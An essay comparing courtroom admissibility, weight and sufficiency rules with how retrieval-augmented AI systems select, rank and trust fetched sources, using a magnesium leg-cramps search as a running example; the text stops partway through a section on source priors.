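# Admissibility standards for sources cited by retrieval-augmented AI

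## How courts admit evidence and how AI systems choose sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents that a search step has just fetched, and usually cites some of them. AI search engines work this way, as do many company chatbots that answer from internal files. In law, evidence is admissible if a court may consider it at all. Judges settle that yes-or-no question before anyone decides how much to believe the evidence. An admissibility standard for RAG would be a set of rules on which fetched documents the model may use in its answer.

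Suppose someone asks an AI search system whether magnesium supplements stop leg cramps at night. The system might find six pages:

- a review of randomized trials in a medical journal
- a newspaper story about that review
- a page from a shop that sells magnesium
- a manufacturer's summary of its own study, with no account of the method
- a forum post by a man whose cramps went away
- a health article with no author and no date

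The list is invented but will look familiar to anyone who has searched the web for health advice. All six pages are about magnesium and cramps, and each would help answer the question if its contents were true. The remaining question is which of them the system may repeat to the person who asked.

### From a question to a cited answer

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides the RAG pipeline into seven stages. The first, indexing, happens before anyone asks a question. Software converts web pages and files into plain text, cuts the text into chunks of a few hundred words and stores each chunk in a searchable form. The textbook recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship with the text, so some of the facts that an admissibility test would need can be available from the start. However, a chunk cut from the middle of the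 shop's page may contain no hint that a shop wrote it.

The system usually rewrites a question before searching. A model may add synonyms ("nocturnal" for "at night"), split a complicated question into simpler ones, or draft a hypothetical answer and search for text that resembles it. The last method, known as HyDE, works because documents look more like answers than questions. The risk, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, is that the retriever will match the generated text whether or not the collection supports it. If the draft is "magnesium relaxes the muscles and relieves cramps", the shop's page is probably an excellent match.

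In the next step, retrieval, the system compares the queries with the stored chunks by shared words, similarity of meaning, or both, and collects the closest matches. In the textbook's sample code, this step returns 200 candidates.

Similarity of meaning is a rough guide, so many systems then use a slower, more accurate model to rerank the candidates and put the most relevant ones first. *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) reports that this two-stage arrangement has become common in production. However, *CiteGuard-RAG* (2026), a system for questions about legal documents, leaves out reranking because a simple reranker based on word overlap and legal cue words made its results worse.

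The system then discards most of the candidates. The textbook's sample code passes only 8 of the 200 to the language model. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports experiments that saved the top 20 chunks for each query and gave the model five. Systems commonly remove near-duplicates around this point too.

This cut keeps documents out, but it differs from an admissibility rule because whether a chunk gets through depends on the other chunks it is ranked against. The forum post may rank ninth when the web is full of good pages on cramps, and second when the question concerns a rare condition that hardly anyone has written about. A bar on anonymous testimonials would exclude the post in both cases, even if nothing better existed.

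The surviving chunks go into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. Designers can add instructions on how far to trust the material. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a study of how heavily models rely on supplied evidence, uses two such instructions. The "strict" one requires the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The "soft" one tells the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. Both instructions apply to the documents as a batch, so neither distinguishes the medical review from the shop.

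Finally, the system attaches citations, which let a reader check the answer. They are weaker evidence of how the system produced it, because a citation may only supply a source for something the model had already learned, as Tang and colleagues note.

In older systems, a designer fixes the order of these steps. In agentic systems, which make up much of the recent work in the survey, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

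### From an offer of evidence to a verdict

US federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the text as amended to December 2024. In a jury trial, the parties offer evidence, the judge acts as gatekeeper by deciding what is admissible, and the jury acts as factfinder by weighing the admitted evidence. In a trial without a jury, the judge is both gatekeeper and factfinder.

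In *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, the law professor Sachin Pandya (2025) uses a hypothetical case to illustrate all the steps. A man is shot but does not see who fired. He sues his roommate, who denies shooting him. The man's lawyer has learned that the roommate kept a gun in their apartment, and the question is whether the jury may hear about it.

The first test is relevance. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable, provided that the fact matters to the case. One way to make this exact is the likelihood ratio. Write *E* for the evidence (the roommate kept a gun) and *X* for the disputed fact (the roommate fired the shot). Then

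LR = P(*E* given *X*) / P(*E* given not-*X*)

and *E* is relevant whenever the ratio differs from 1. Pandya supposes that a household gun turns up in 80 percent of cases in which a household member was the shooter and in 9.6 percent of the others. The ratio is 0.80/0.096, or about 8.3, so the gun is relevant. That the roommate ate nachos last week presumably has a ratio of 1, and is not. The threshold is low on purpose. The federal committee's note to the rule, which the Hawaii State Legislature quotes in the commentary to its own version, calls any stricter requirement "unworkable and unrealistic".

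The likelihood ratio is a useful but disputed model of Rule 401. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of a defendant who drove to a certain town on a certain day. The prosecution says he went to commit a murder, and the defense says he went to visit his mother. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its ratio would be 1, yet a court would admit the evidence. Some scholars therefore prefer to call evidence relevant when it supports or forms part of a party's explanation of events.

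Rule 402 then makes relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise. Irrelevant evidence is never admissible. Rules that keep out a class of relevant evidence are called exclusionary rules. The best known is the rule against hearsay, which roughly means second-hand statements.

Rule 403 is a more flexible ground for exclusion. The judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury, wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning its power to prove the point. The defense could object, for example, that jurors who dislike guns might want to punish the roommate for owning one. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, the evidence comes in if the two are about equal.

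Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible and may consider nearly anything in doing so, including material that the jury could never see. The judge must find that the facts needed for admission are more likely true than not, a standard the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bourjaily v. United States* in 1987. The judge does not have to find that the evidence itself is probably true.

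Rule 104(b) sets a lower bar when evidence matters only if some other fact is true. Suppose a gun matters only if it was already in the apartment on the day of the shooting. The judge then checks only whether there is enough proof for a jury to find that it was. The reason, according to a committee comment published by the Minnesota Legislature, is that a judge who decided such questions outright would take over much of the jury's job.

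If the judge excludes the gun, Rule 103(d) requires the court, as far as practicable, to keep anyone from suggesting its existence to the jury "by any means". If a judge admits evidence for one purpose but not another, Rule 105 entitles a party to have the judge tell the jury so. A retrieval system could use a similar limit, because the shop's page is decent evidence of what the shop claims about magnesium but poor evidence of what magnesium does.

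### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

If the judge lets the jury hear about the gun, the jury still has to decide its weight, which is how far it should move their conclusion. Jurors may give admissible evidence no weight at all, for instance when they think an eyewitness is lying. By Pandya's figures, the gun deserves a fair amount of weight, because a likelihood ratio of 8.3 multiplies the odds that the roommate fired by 8.3.

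The plaintiff wins if the evidence as a whole is sufficient, meaning that it reaches the standard of proof. In most US civil cases the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, usually understood as a probability above one half. Pandya assumes that household members are the shooters in 15 percent of cases like this one. Out of 1,000 such cases, 150 have a household shooter, and 120 of those involve a household gun, as do about 82 of the other 850. The probability that the roommate fired, given the gun, is therefore 120/202, or about 59 percent, which is just enough to meet the standard.

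If the starting figure is 10 percent instead of 15, the final probability falls to about 48 percent and the plaintiff loses, even though the gun is just as admissible and its likelihood ratio is still 8.3. In a criminal trial, even the original 59 percent would be far too low. Courts refuse to put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", though scholars often use 90 or 95 percent for the sake of discussion.

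Standards of proof differ because mistakes differ in cost. The legal scholar John Kaplan worked this out in 1968, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula. Let *D*<sub>ag</sub> be the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *D*<sub>ci</sub> the harm of convicting an innocent one. Convicting does less expected harm than acquitting only when the probability of guilt is above

1 / (1 + *D*<sub>ag</sub>/*D*<sub>ci</sub>)

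If a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are equally harmful, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 0.5. If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse, the threshold rises to about 0.91. The designer of a retrieval system could use the same arithmetic to decide when the system should decline to answer for lack of adequate evidence. A wrong drug dose does far more harm than an unanswered question, while a wrong release date for a film does very little.

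Treating sufficiency as a number faces a serious objection, which also bears on Pandya's example. Suppose a bus injures someone in the dark, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that one company owns 75 percent of the buses in town. The probability that the bus was the company's is well above one half, yet most lawyers would say the company should not lose on that evidence alone. A statistic about buses in general does not connect this company to this accident, though philosophers still disagree about what is missing. The gun evidence looks uncomfortably similar, since every figure in the calculation describes "cases like this one", so I would not base the verdict on 59 percent.

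### The two procedures side by side

| Step | US federal court | Typical RAG system |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to look for | The law behind the claim fixes which facts matter | A model rewrites the question into search queries |
| Gathering | The parties offer evidence | The retriever collects passages similar to the queries |
| Relevance | Yes or no (Rule 401) | A score, often revised by a reranker; the top few passages go through |
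| **Permission to use relevant material** | **The judge can keep it out (Rules 402 and 403), in a ruling under Rule 104** | **Usually missing** |
| Weight | The jury, or a judge sitting alone | The language model, as it writes |
| Sufficiency | The standard of proof | An instruction to abstain if the evidence is too thin, often with no stated threshold |
| Record | Objections and rulings, open to appeal | Citations, and sometimes logs |

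Most retrieval systems lack the step in the bold row, which is to judge a document relevant and still bar the model from using it.

Many research systems do discard passages, and Tang and colleagues describe several. Sparse RAG assesses each candidate passage and keeps or drops it, FilCo keeps only the sentences that help the model answer, and Corrective RAG evaluates the retrieved passages and searches the web when they are poor. These systems usually drop a passage because it is off topic, redundant or unhelpful. Those are tests of relevance and usefulness, and the shop's page could pass all of them. Commercial search companies may also run filters that a survey of published research would miss.

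*FAIR-RAG* (2025) illustrates the gap. It describes one step as a check on the relevance and quality of the evidence, which discards low-quality information. But the prompt for that step tells the model to "BE INCLUSIVE" and to keep a document when in doubt. The model may reject only duplicates and documents about completely different people or topics, so all six magnesium pages would pass this check. This is a sensible way to avoid losing a useful fact, but it leaves the judgment of quality almost entirely to the model that writes the answer.

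AI retrieval has one real counterpart to exclusion, which is access control. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend that a production system apply access controls at retrieval time, so that an employee's question cannot retrieve files the employee has no right to read. Such a file stays out even if it is relevant and accurate. The closest legal equivalent is privilege, which protects confidences such as those between lawyer and client. Access controls show that a yes-or-no bar is easy enough to add to a pipeline, though this one protects secrecy and does not improve accuracy.

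Sufficiency has a closer match in *CiteGuard-RAG*, whose prompt requires the model to answer only from the retrieved sources and to give a fixed refusal when they do not contain enough information. But a model can follow that instruction and still rely on the shop's page, which contains plenty of information about magnesium and cramps.

In court, the opposing party also has an interest in keeping bad evidence out. A judge often rules on admissibility because that party has objected, and under Rule 103 a party who does not object in time generally cannot challenge the ruling on appeal. An ordinary retrieval system has no one to object to a source. The shop will not object to its own page, and the user has not seen the page when the system selects it. In an agentic system, a single model may gather the evidence, weigh it and decide that it is enough.

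Courts in continental Europe put less effort into the step in bold and rely more on free evaluation, in which professional judges consider the evidence and give each item the weight they think it deserves. The broader view that all relevant evidence should be admitted and weighed this way is called free proof, and today's retrieval systems are closer to it than to the Federal Rules. *Standards and Methods of Proof* (2025), a comparative article, warns that free proof widens the range of evidence but does not by itself make the findings accurate, and that a court that considers everything may still reach the truth only by chance.

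## Excluding weak evidence or giving it less weight

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to abolish nearly all the rules of evidence. English courts in his time refused to hear whole classes of witnesses, and he attacked such exclusions in his five-volume *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). By 1900 most of the rules he attacked were gone. Twining (2019), in *Bentham's Theory of Evidence*, doubts that Bentham's direct influence was the reason, but observes that nearly everyone now assumes something like his view. Outside the courts, people mostly weigh evidence without binding rules about what they may consider.

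### Bentham's argument for free proof

Barzun (2008), in *Rules of Weight*, and Ehrenberg (2015), in *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge*, both set out Bentham's reasoning. It comes to five premises:

1. The main purpose of legal procedure is "rectitude of decision", which means applying the law to the true facts. Avoiding delay, vexation and expense is a secondary purpose.
2. Any relevant evidence can help a court find the true facts.
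3. The worth of a piece of evidence depends on its particulars, and no rule written in advance can capture them all. A fixed rule will keep out some good evidence, let in some bad evidence, or both.
4. Ordinary people can judge those particulars. They decide every day whom to believe, and a court can warn them about common causes of error.
5. Deciding wrongly because evidence was missing is worse than deciding wrongly because evidence was imperfect. A retrial can correct the second kind of mistake once it comes to light.

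If all five hold, a court should hear everything relevant unless the burden of hearing it is too great. Bentham took the same position in the *Introductory View* (*The Works, Volume VI*). He listed delay, vexation and expense as possible grounds for exclusion, but held that fear of deceiving the court can never justify it. Instead of exclusion, he proposed cautionary instructions that would tell judges, for example, how money, power, reputation or sympathy tends to distort a witness's testimony, and leave them to apply the advice.

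Bentham was less absolute about hearsay than his reputation suggests. Ehrenberg notes that he classed it as "makeshift" evidence and would have admitted it only when the court could not question the original speaker without too much trouble, which would have excluded most hearsay. Under the same rule, a system answering the magnesium question would fetch the medical review and ignore the newspaper story about it, but would use the story if it could not find the review.

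Pure free proof also needs a patient and disinterested inquirer. Risinger (2010), in *Inquiry, Relevance, Rules of Exclusion and Evidentiary Reform*, imagines someone investigating, as a private project, whether anyone knew in advance of Lee Harvey Oswald's plan to shoot President Kennedy. That person can read everything, take years, and even consult a Ouija board. When a decision has a deadline and people stand to lose by it, free proof lets one side stall by offering endless evidence. A retrieval system has a few seconds and room for a handful of passages, so it needs some limit on what it reads. Bentham could accept that limit because it reduces delay and expense, but he would not have accepted excluding the shop's page on the ground that it might fool the model.

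### Good's theorem

The second premise has a mathematical counterpart. Suppose you are betting on a horse. You could work out its chances from one fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and everything else you know. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so in 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why you should base your bet on the second. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof.

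Good's reasoner must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Each act has a utility under each hypothesis, which is a number for how good the act's outcome would be if that hypothesis were true. The reasoner picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. Before choosing, the reasoner may make a free observation with several possible results.

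Write *V*(*j*, *k*) for the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the observation has result *k*. In full, it is the sum over all hypotheses *H* of P(*H*) × P(*k* given *H*) × the utility of act *j* if *H* is true. Then

expected utility of choosing now = max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *V*(*j*, *k*)

expected utility of looking first = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *V*(*j*, *k*)

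The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the possible results, while someone who looks first can pick the best act for each. Looking first cannot do worse, because that person can still pick the same act every time. It does better if some result would change the choice.

For instance, suppose you must answer yes or no, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and you start with a 50 percent probability that the answer is yes. A free test is positive in 80 percent of the cases where the answer is yes and in 20 percent of the cases where it is no. You will be right half the time without the test and 80 percent of the time with it. If you had started at 90 percent, a negative result would only lower the probability of yes to 69 percent. You would still answer yes, so the test would neither help nor hurt.

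Ayer had asked why we should use the evidence we already have. Good replied that the argument for gathering new evidence covers this case too, because looking through existing records is itself an observation, and one that usually takes little effort. His reply applies well to retrieval, where the documents are already available and the question is whether the model should read them.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished for decades, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to search, contains a version for retrieval, in which gathering information never leaves an agent more uncertain on average "under ideal Bayesian updates".

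Good's reasoner has coherent probabilities and updates them correctly, and the evidence takes no money, time or effort to get. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions, including a technical one on the starting probabilities. The choice of act must not change the probabilities of the hypotheses, and the reasoner must be dynamically consistent, which roughly means that they will later carry out the plan that looks best now.

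The theorem also uses the reasoner's own probabilities to calculate the expected gain from reading a source. Under the theorem, someone who trusts a bad source too much should therefore expect to gain by reading it. A designer who knows that a model trusts shops too much can accept Good's proof and still keep the shop's page away from the model.

### When the factfinder gives a source the wrong weight

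The likelihood ratio from the gun case shows when excluding a source helps. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the measure's common use in evidence law to Lempert's *Modeling Relevance* (1977). Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.5 that magnesium relieves cramps, then reads a page that says it does, and that it treats every such page as if its ratio were 5. Starting from even odds, a likelihood ratio of *L* gives a probability of *L*/(1 + *L*).

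| True likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Page admitted and treated as 5 | Page excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The page in the first row is nearly worthless, and admitting it increases the model's error from 0.05 to 0.29. The page in the second row is good evidence, though the model slightly overrates it, and excluding it increases the error from 0.03 to 0.30.

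So exclusion brings the model closer to the truth when misweighing the evidence would cause a larger error than ignoring it. For the page with a true ratio of 1.2, exclusion is better once the model treats the ratio as more than about 1.44, which is a small exaggeration. For the page with a true ratio of 4, no exaggeration is large enough to make exclusion better. Even if the model treated that page as conclusive and put the probability at 1.0, it would be 0.20 from the correct figure, while excluding the page would leave it at 0.50, which is 0.30 away. If the model underweights a page, excluding it never helps, because exclusion gives the page no weight at all.

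Excluding a page can lead to a better decision even when it leaves the model further from the correct probability. Suppose a system should answer only above 0.91, because a wrong answer would do ten times as much harm as a refusal. If the correct probability is 0.80, it should decline. A model that treats the good page's ratio of 4 as 20 will reach 0.95 and answer. If a filter removes the page, the model stays at 0.50 and correctly declines. Exclusion looks better as the threshold for answering rises, because overconfidence then does more harm.

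### Rules for whole classes of evidence

Bentham would say the example shows only that this page deserves less weight, and that someone should tell the factfinder so. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer replies that judging each item on its particulars goes wrong too often. Schauer's *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* (2008) defends rules that keep out whole classes of evidence, and compares them with rule-consequentialism, the ethical theory that people should follow the rules that would have the best results overall, even when breaking one would do more good. Schauer also argues that law in general works this way. For example, a speed limit binds the careful driver on an empty road because a law that let all drivers judge their own safety would do worse.

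Schauer can therefore grant Bentham's third premise, that a fixed rule will sometimes exclude good evidence. The rule is still worth having if its errors are smaller than those the factfinder would make without it. Suppose some shop pages have a true ratio of 4 and the rest 1.2, and the model treats them all as 5. By the figures in the table, barring every shop page gives a smaller average error than admitting them all if fewer than about 48 percent have a true ratio of 4. The rule would then be worth having even if it excluded all the good evidence in a class that was nearly half good.

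The main evidence that people are bad at weighing evidence comes from psychology, and Barzun reviews much of it. In one experiment, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people how likely it was that a coin was biased, given the results of some spins. The participants paid too much attention to how lopsided the results were and too little to the number of spins, so a few lopsided spins convinced them too easily. In another study, a simple statistical rule based on a personality test separated neurotic from psychotic patients better than the judgment of 29 people who saw the same data, many of whom had doctorates in psychology. Experts seem to be good at spotting which factors matter but so poor at weighting them that giving every factor the same weight can beat their judgment.

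Schauer concludes from such research that rules of evidence should bind judges as well as juries. Many judges disagree. Ehrenberg notes that judges tend to relax the rules when they sit without a jury, believing themselves close to Bentham's ideal factfinder. Critics of the psychological research question how far results from puzzles about coins apply in a courtroom. The fact that people weigh evidence badly also does not make any particular rule a good one. For example, the shop-page rule does worse than free proof if 60 percent of the pages are good, so someone has to find out the percentage to choose between them.

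Allen and Leiter (2001), in *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence*, turn that into a general method. For each rule meant to help find the truth, they would ask whether it makes real jurors more likely to reach true beliefs, a question only empirical research can settle. They add that a rule must not require reasoning that jurors cannot manage.

### Knowledge and other aims besides truth

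Ehrenberg defends exclusion on the basis of contextualism rather than psychology. Contextualism is the view that the standard for knowing something changes with the setting. A neighbor's remark that the bakery closes at six is enough for you to say over coffee that you know when it closes, but it would not be enough if someone's liberty depended on the closing time. We rely on hearsay in everyday life, and Ehrenberg thinks that admitting it pulls a trial toward everyday standards. Courts would then find facts too easily, and might apply a laxer standard to one defendant than to another. He would therefore exclude even some reliable hearsay.

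This argument is ingenious, but it would have courts accept less accuracy in exchange for knowledge. Enoch, Fisher and Spectre, in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, call that "knowledge fetishism". They ask how many extra false convictions you would accept, if you were designing the legal system your children will live under, so that its findings counted as knowledge more often. If the answer is none, then knowledge matters to a court only as a means to accuracy. Ehrenberg can still object that trying people by different standards is unfair. That is a serious concern, but it rests on fairness, and the theory of knowledge adds little to it.

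However, Enoch and colleagues do not think truth is the law's only aim, which counts against Bentham's first premise. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence that may be accurate, probably to give the police a reason to obey the law. Under Rule 407, a plaintiff cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because the rule is meant to encourage repairs. Enoch and colleagues think incentives also help explain the bus case, since a company with most of the buses in town would gain less from driving carefully if it had to pay whenever nobody could identify the bus.

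The privilege between lawyer and client is the clearest example. Bentham attacked it because it can hide the truth from the court. He argued that an innocent client has nothing to fear from the lawyer's testimony, so abolishing the privilege would only leave guilty clients with less help "in the way of concerting a false defence". But an innocent person may have told a lawyer things that look bad. Bentham himself accepted an exception in *The Works, Volume VI*, where he would exclude what a Catholic says in confession on grounds of vexation.

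The first premise is therefore false as a description of evidence law as a whole, but this does little to help someone who wants to filter web pages for reliability. Privilege can be worth having even if it makes verdicts less accurate, because it protects something else. The only purpose of a bar on anonymous health articles is to improve the answers, so it has no justification if it makes them worse.

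### Rules of weight

Both sides have so far considered only whether to admit or exclude evidence. Barzun defends a third option, which he calls rules of weight. These admit a class of evidence but set how much weight the factfinder should give it. In Risinger's terms, they leave free proof alone but restrict "free inference", the freedom to evaluate the evidence however seems best.

Such rules are much older than Bentham. In medieval Roman law, "full proof" of a serious crime such as murder required at least two witnesses. A single witness was "half proof", which allowed the court to torture the defendant for a confession. The system seems cruel, and also crude because it counted all sworn witnesses equally. In theory, it was meant to protect defendants from judges who could otherwise convict as they pleased, and two witnesses rarely obliged a judge to convict. The two-witness rule partly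 survives in the US Constitution, which requires two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court, for a treason conviction.

Geoffrey Gilbert's *The Law of Evidence*, published in 1754, ranked evidence in much more detail. Gilbert placed written evidence above unwritten, sealed documents above unsealed ones, and public seals above private ones. He also gave one witness who said that something had happened more weight than several who said it had not, because those who denied it might not have known. This last rule makes some sense, but the ranking as a whole makes less, since a sealed document can contain a lie. Bentham's main target was the ranking as a whole.

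The idea came back in 1908, when the lawyer Charles Moore published a treatise that used thousands of court decisions to derive rules for weighing testimony. According to Moore's cases, people remember their own actions better than others remember them, and witnesses are bad at estimating the length of short, eventful periods. The treatise also sorts witnesses by race, which shows how rules of weight can give the force of law to the prejudices of the people who write them.

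John Henry Wigmore, the leading American evidence scholar of the period, called the whole project "moral treason". He argued that only the jury should decide how much weight evidence deserves. His teacher James Bradley Thayer had already written that the law "has no mandamus to the logical faculty" (a mandamus is a court order to perform a duty). Their view won, and Moore was soon forgotten.

Barzun answers that courts already limit juries in many ways, and that juries now decide very little. In 2002 they decided 1.2 percent of the civil cases resolved in federal district courts. Government agencies, which have no juries, routinely used rules of weight when he wrote. The Social Security Administration generally gave more weight to the doctor who had treated a claimant than to other doctors. The Environmental Protection Agency gave little weight to company officers' claims, made without documents,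 that their company could not afford a fine.

Barzun distinguishes rules that lower the value of a class of evidence from stricter ones that make it insufficient on its own. In the magnesium question, under the milder kind of rule, the model would give the manufacturer's study little weight. Under the stricter kind, the model could not claim that magnesium works if that study were its only support.

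Giving weak evidence less weight can work better than either admitting it at full weight or excluding it. In the shop pages example, half the pages have a true ratio of 4 and half have a true ratio of 1.2. The model misses the correct probability by an average of 0.16 if it treats every page's ratio as 5, 0.17 if a filter excludes all the pages, and 0.13 if it follows an instruction to treat every ratio as 2. The gain is modest, but unlike exclusion, this rule still gives the good pages some weight.

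Research on juries gives little reason to assume that an instruction will be followed. In a 1959 study, mock jurors who learned that a defendant had insurance awarded higher damages if a judge told them to disregard it than if no one mentioned it again. Barzun blames much of the general failure of jury instructions on legal jargon, and cites a study in which rewriting them in plain language raised comprehension by 35 to 40 percent. But jurors can understand an instruction and still be unable to carry it out.

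A decade later, Twining thought that rules of weight were returning through medicine and software. His doctor had brought up an algorithm that ranked types of evidence, with repeated randomized trials at the top and expert opinion near the bottom, which reminded Twining of Gilbert. The comparison is a little unfair to the algorithm, because researchers can check whether randomized trials predict a treatment's effects better than experts do, and Gilbert had no comparable evidence about seals. Source priors, the reliability scores that some retrieval systems give to websites, are also rules of weight, and the same check applies to them.

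### A factfinder that can be tested and retrained

It is easier to test how a language model weighs evidence than how a jury does. A model can answer the same question a thousand times, with and without a given document, and its designers can try it on questions whose answers they already know. A jury hears one case and disbands, and in most cases nobody learns for certain what happened. Researchers use mock juries, but mock jurors have less at stake and usually hear a shortened case.

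Suppose the designers collect a large set of health claims, half of them true, and find that shop pages support 60 percent of the true ones and 50 percent of the false ones. The true likelihood ratio of a supporting shop page is 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. Next they ask the model how probable each claim is, first with no document and then with a supporting shop page in the prompt. If the page typically moves the model from 0.50 to 0.83, the model's implied ratio is about 5. The choice between admitting and excluding this class of page for this model depends on these two ratios.

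Bentham's fourth premise is that the factfinder can weigh evidence properly. Designers can measure how well a model does this, whereas for jurors it was a matter of faith or general psychology. Models misweigh evidence, as people do, but a designer can train a model to trust shop pages less until the measured ratio is close to the true one. Excluding those pages would then only throw away information. Bentham's preference for instruction over exclusion is therefore more practical for a model, which can be retrained, than it was for a jury.

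Schauer's argument also applies here, but its conclusion is temporary. An exclusion rule that helped one model may hurt a later one that weighs the same pages better, so someone has to repeat the measurements whenever the model changes. Exclusion is easier to enforce in software than in a courtroom. Barzun observes that a judge sitting alone has often read a document before ruling it inadmissible, and may be unable to forget it. Risinger replies that some rules, such as a ban on all written evidence, would let the judge decide by "the package" without reading the document. A retrieval system can also exclude a document based on its content, because a separate program can read the whole document and delete it before any of the text reaches the answering model.

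Wigmore's objection to rules of weight hardly applies, since nobody owes a language model the freedom to weigh evidence as it likes. It is less clear whether models follow such rules, but designers can test this by adding the instruction and measuring the ratio again. Ehrenberg's argument carries over least well, because if a system gives accurate answers with well-calibrated probabilities, a further guarantee that its answers count as knowledge adds little. Still, it is worth testing whether a forum post in the prompt makes a model less strict about the other five sources. If it does, casual evidence lowers the standard for everything around it, which is roughly what Ehrenberg fears.

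Retraining does not restore the guarantee in Good's theorem, even for a model that weighs today's pages perfectly. The theorem assumes that the reasoner's choices do not change the probabilities, but publishers write partly for whatever search systems will accept. If a system starts to trust shop pages, more shops will write pages for it, and the true ratio may fall below the one the designers measured. Measuring the ratio also requires questions with known answers. There may be none for a rare disease or last night's news, and the designers will then have to guess how far the ratio from the old questions still holds.

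## How current systems score and rank sources

Retrieval systems that take account of source quality usually do so with a score, which raises or lowers a document's rank but seldom excludes the document. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that work on trustworthy RAG has focused more on accuracy and efficiency than on whether the retrieved sources deserve trust.

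### Links and human raters

PageRank, which Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998, counts a link to a page as a vote for it. Votes from pages with high scores count for more. With *N* pages in all, the score of page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Since the scores depend on one another, the computer starts with equal scores and recalculates until they barely change. Ignoring *d*, a page with a score of 0.004 and four links passes on 0.001 through each link, ten times as much as a page with a score of 0.0001 and a single link.

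Ranking pages by the links they receive worked well because a shop could repeat "magnesium" on its own page as often as it liked, but could not easily get a link from a university hospital. However, links measure attention, and a link is evidence of reliability only if the person who made it has checked the page. People also link to pages they want to mock, and a shop can pay a hundred wellness blogs for links.

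Google also has people rate pages. Under its guidelines (Google, 2025), raters must start with the purpose of the page. Shopping and forum pages can be of the highest or lowest quality, so raters judge each page on its particulars rather than its type. They must also look up what independent sources think of a website and believe them over the website's own account of itself.

Standards are stricter for topics on which bad information could do serious harm, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life". When to go to the emergency room is clearly such a topic, and how often to wash jeans is not. How often to replace a toothbrush falls in between, and magnesium for leg cramps is probably a little more serious. Kaplan's formula for the standard of proof also depends on how much harm an error would do.

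One part of Google's guidelines for raters resembles an admissibility rule. In a passage that custom.legal quotes, Google tells raters that an untrustworthy page rates low however experienced, expert or authoritative it may seem. Unlike this rule, most scoring systems let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another.

The ratings do not directly affect where a page appears. According to Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*, raters often compare results from the current system with results from a proposed change, and their answers show Google whether the change is an improvement. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that since September 2025 the guidelines have included examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's results. Publishers can learn from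 this what Google wants its results to be like, but not why an AI Overview would cite three of the magnesium pages and ignore the other three.

### Lists of domains

Many designers use a list of websites instead. A blocklist excludes the domains on it and admits all others, while an allowlist admits only the domains on it. The choice matters most for sites that nobody has assessed, which make up most of the web. In legal terms, using an allowlist rather than a blocklist shifts the burden of proof from whoever objects to a source to the source itself.

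*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports to help readers decide whether to trust a news article. A reranker first orders the documents by relevance. The system then looks up each document's domain in a published dataset that combines several sets of ratings, and one of its filters selects the three best relevant documents with a trust score of at least 0.7. A domain missing from the dataset scores 0, so this filter would reject a small medical journal that the raters overlooked, just as it would reject the lowest-rated sites.

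The cut-off has an exception. If too few of the top 100 documents qualify, the system keeps "all qualifying relevant documents" among them. It is unclear whether a document must still reach 0.7 to qualify. If it must, the system may end up with one document or none. If it only has to be relevant, the cut-off no longer applies when the sources are poor.

It is also unclear whether the cut-off helped, because Alwasiak and colleagues submitted only one run and had none without the trust filter for comparison. The run's reports generally scored low when graded with human-written scoring guides. They did find that reranking by relevance alone brought up documents from more trusted domains, so relevance and source quality were somewhat correlated in their collection.

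### Source priors

A source prior is a reliability score that a source has before anyone looks at its particular claim. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a very simple version:

score = similarity × prior

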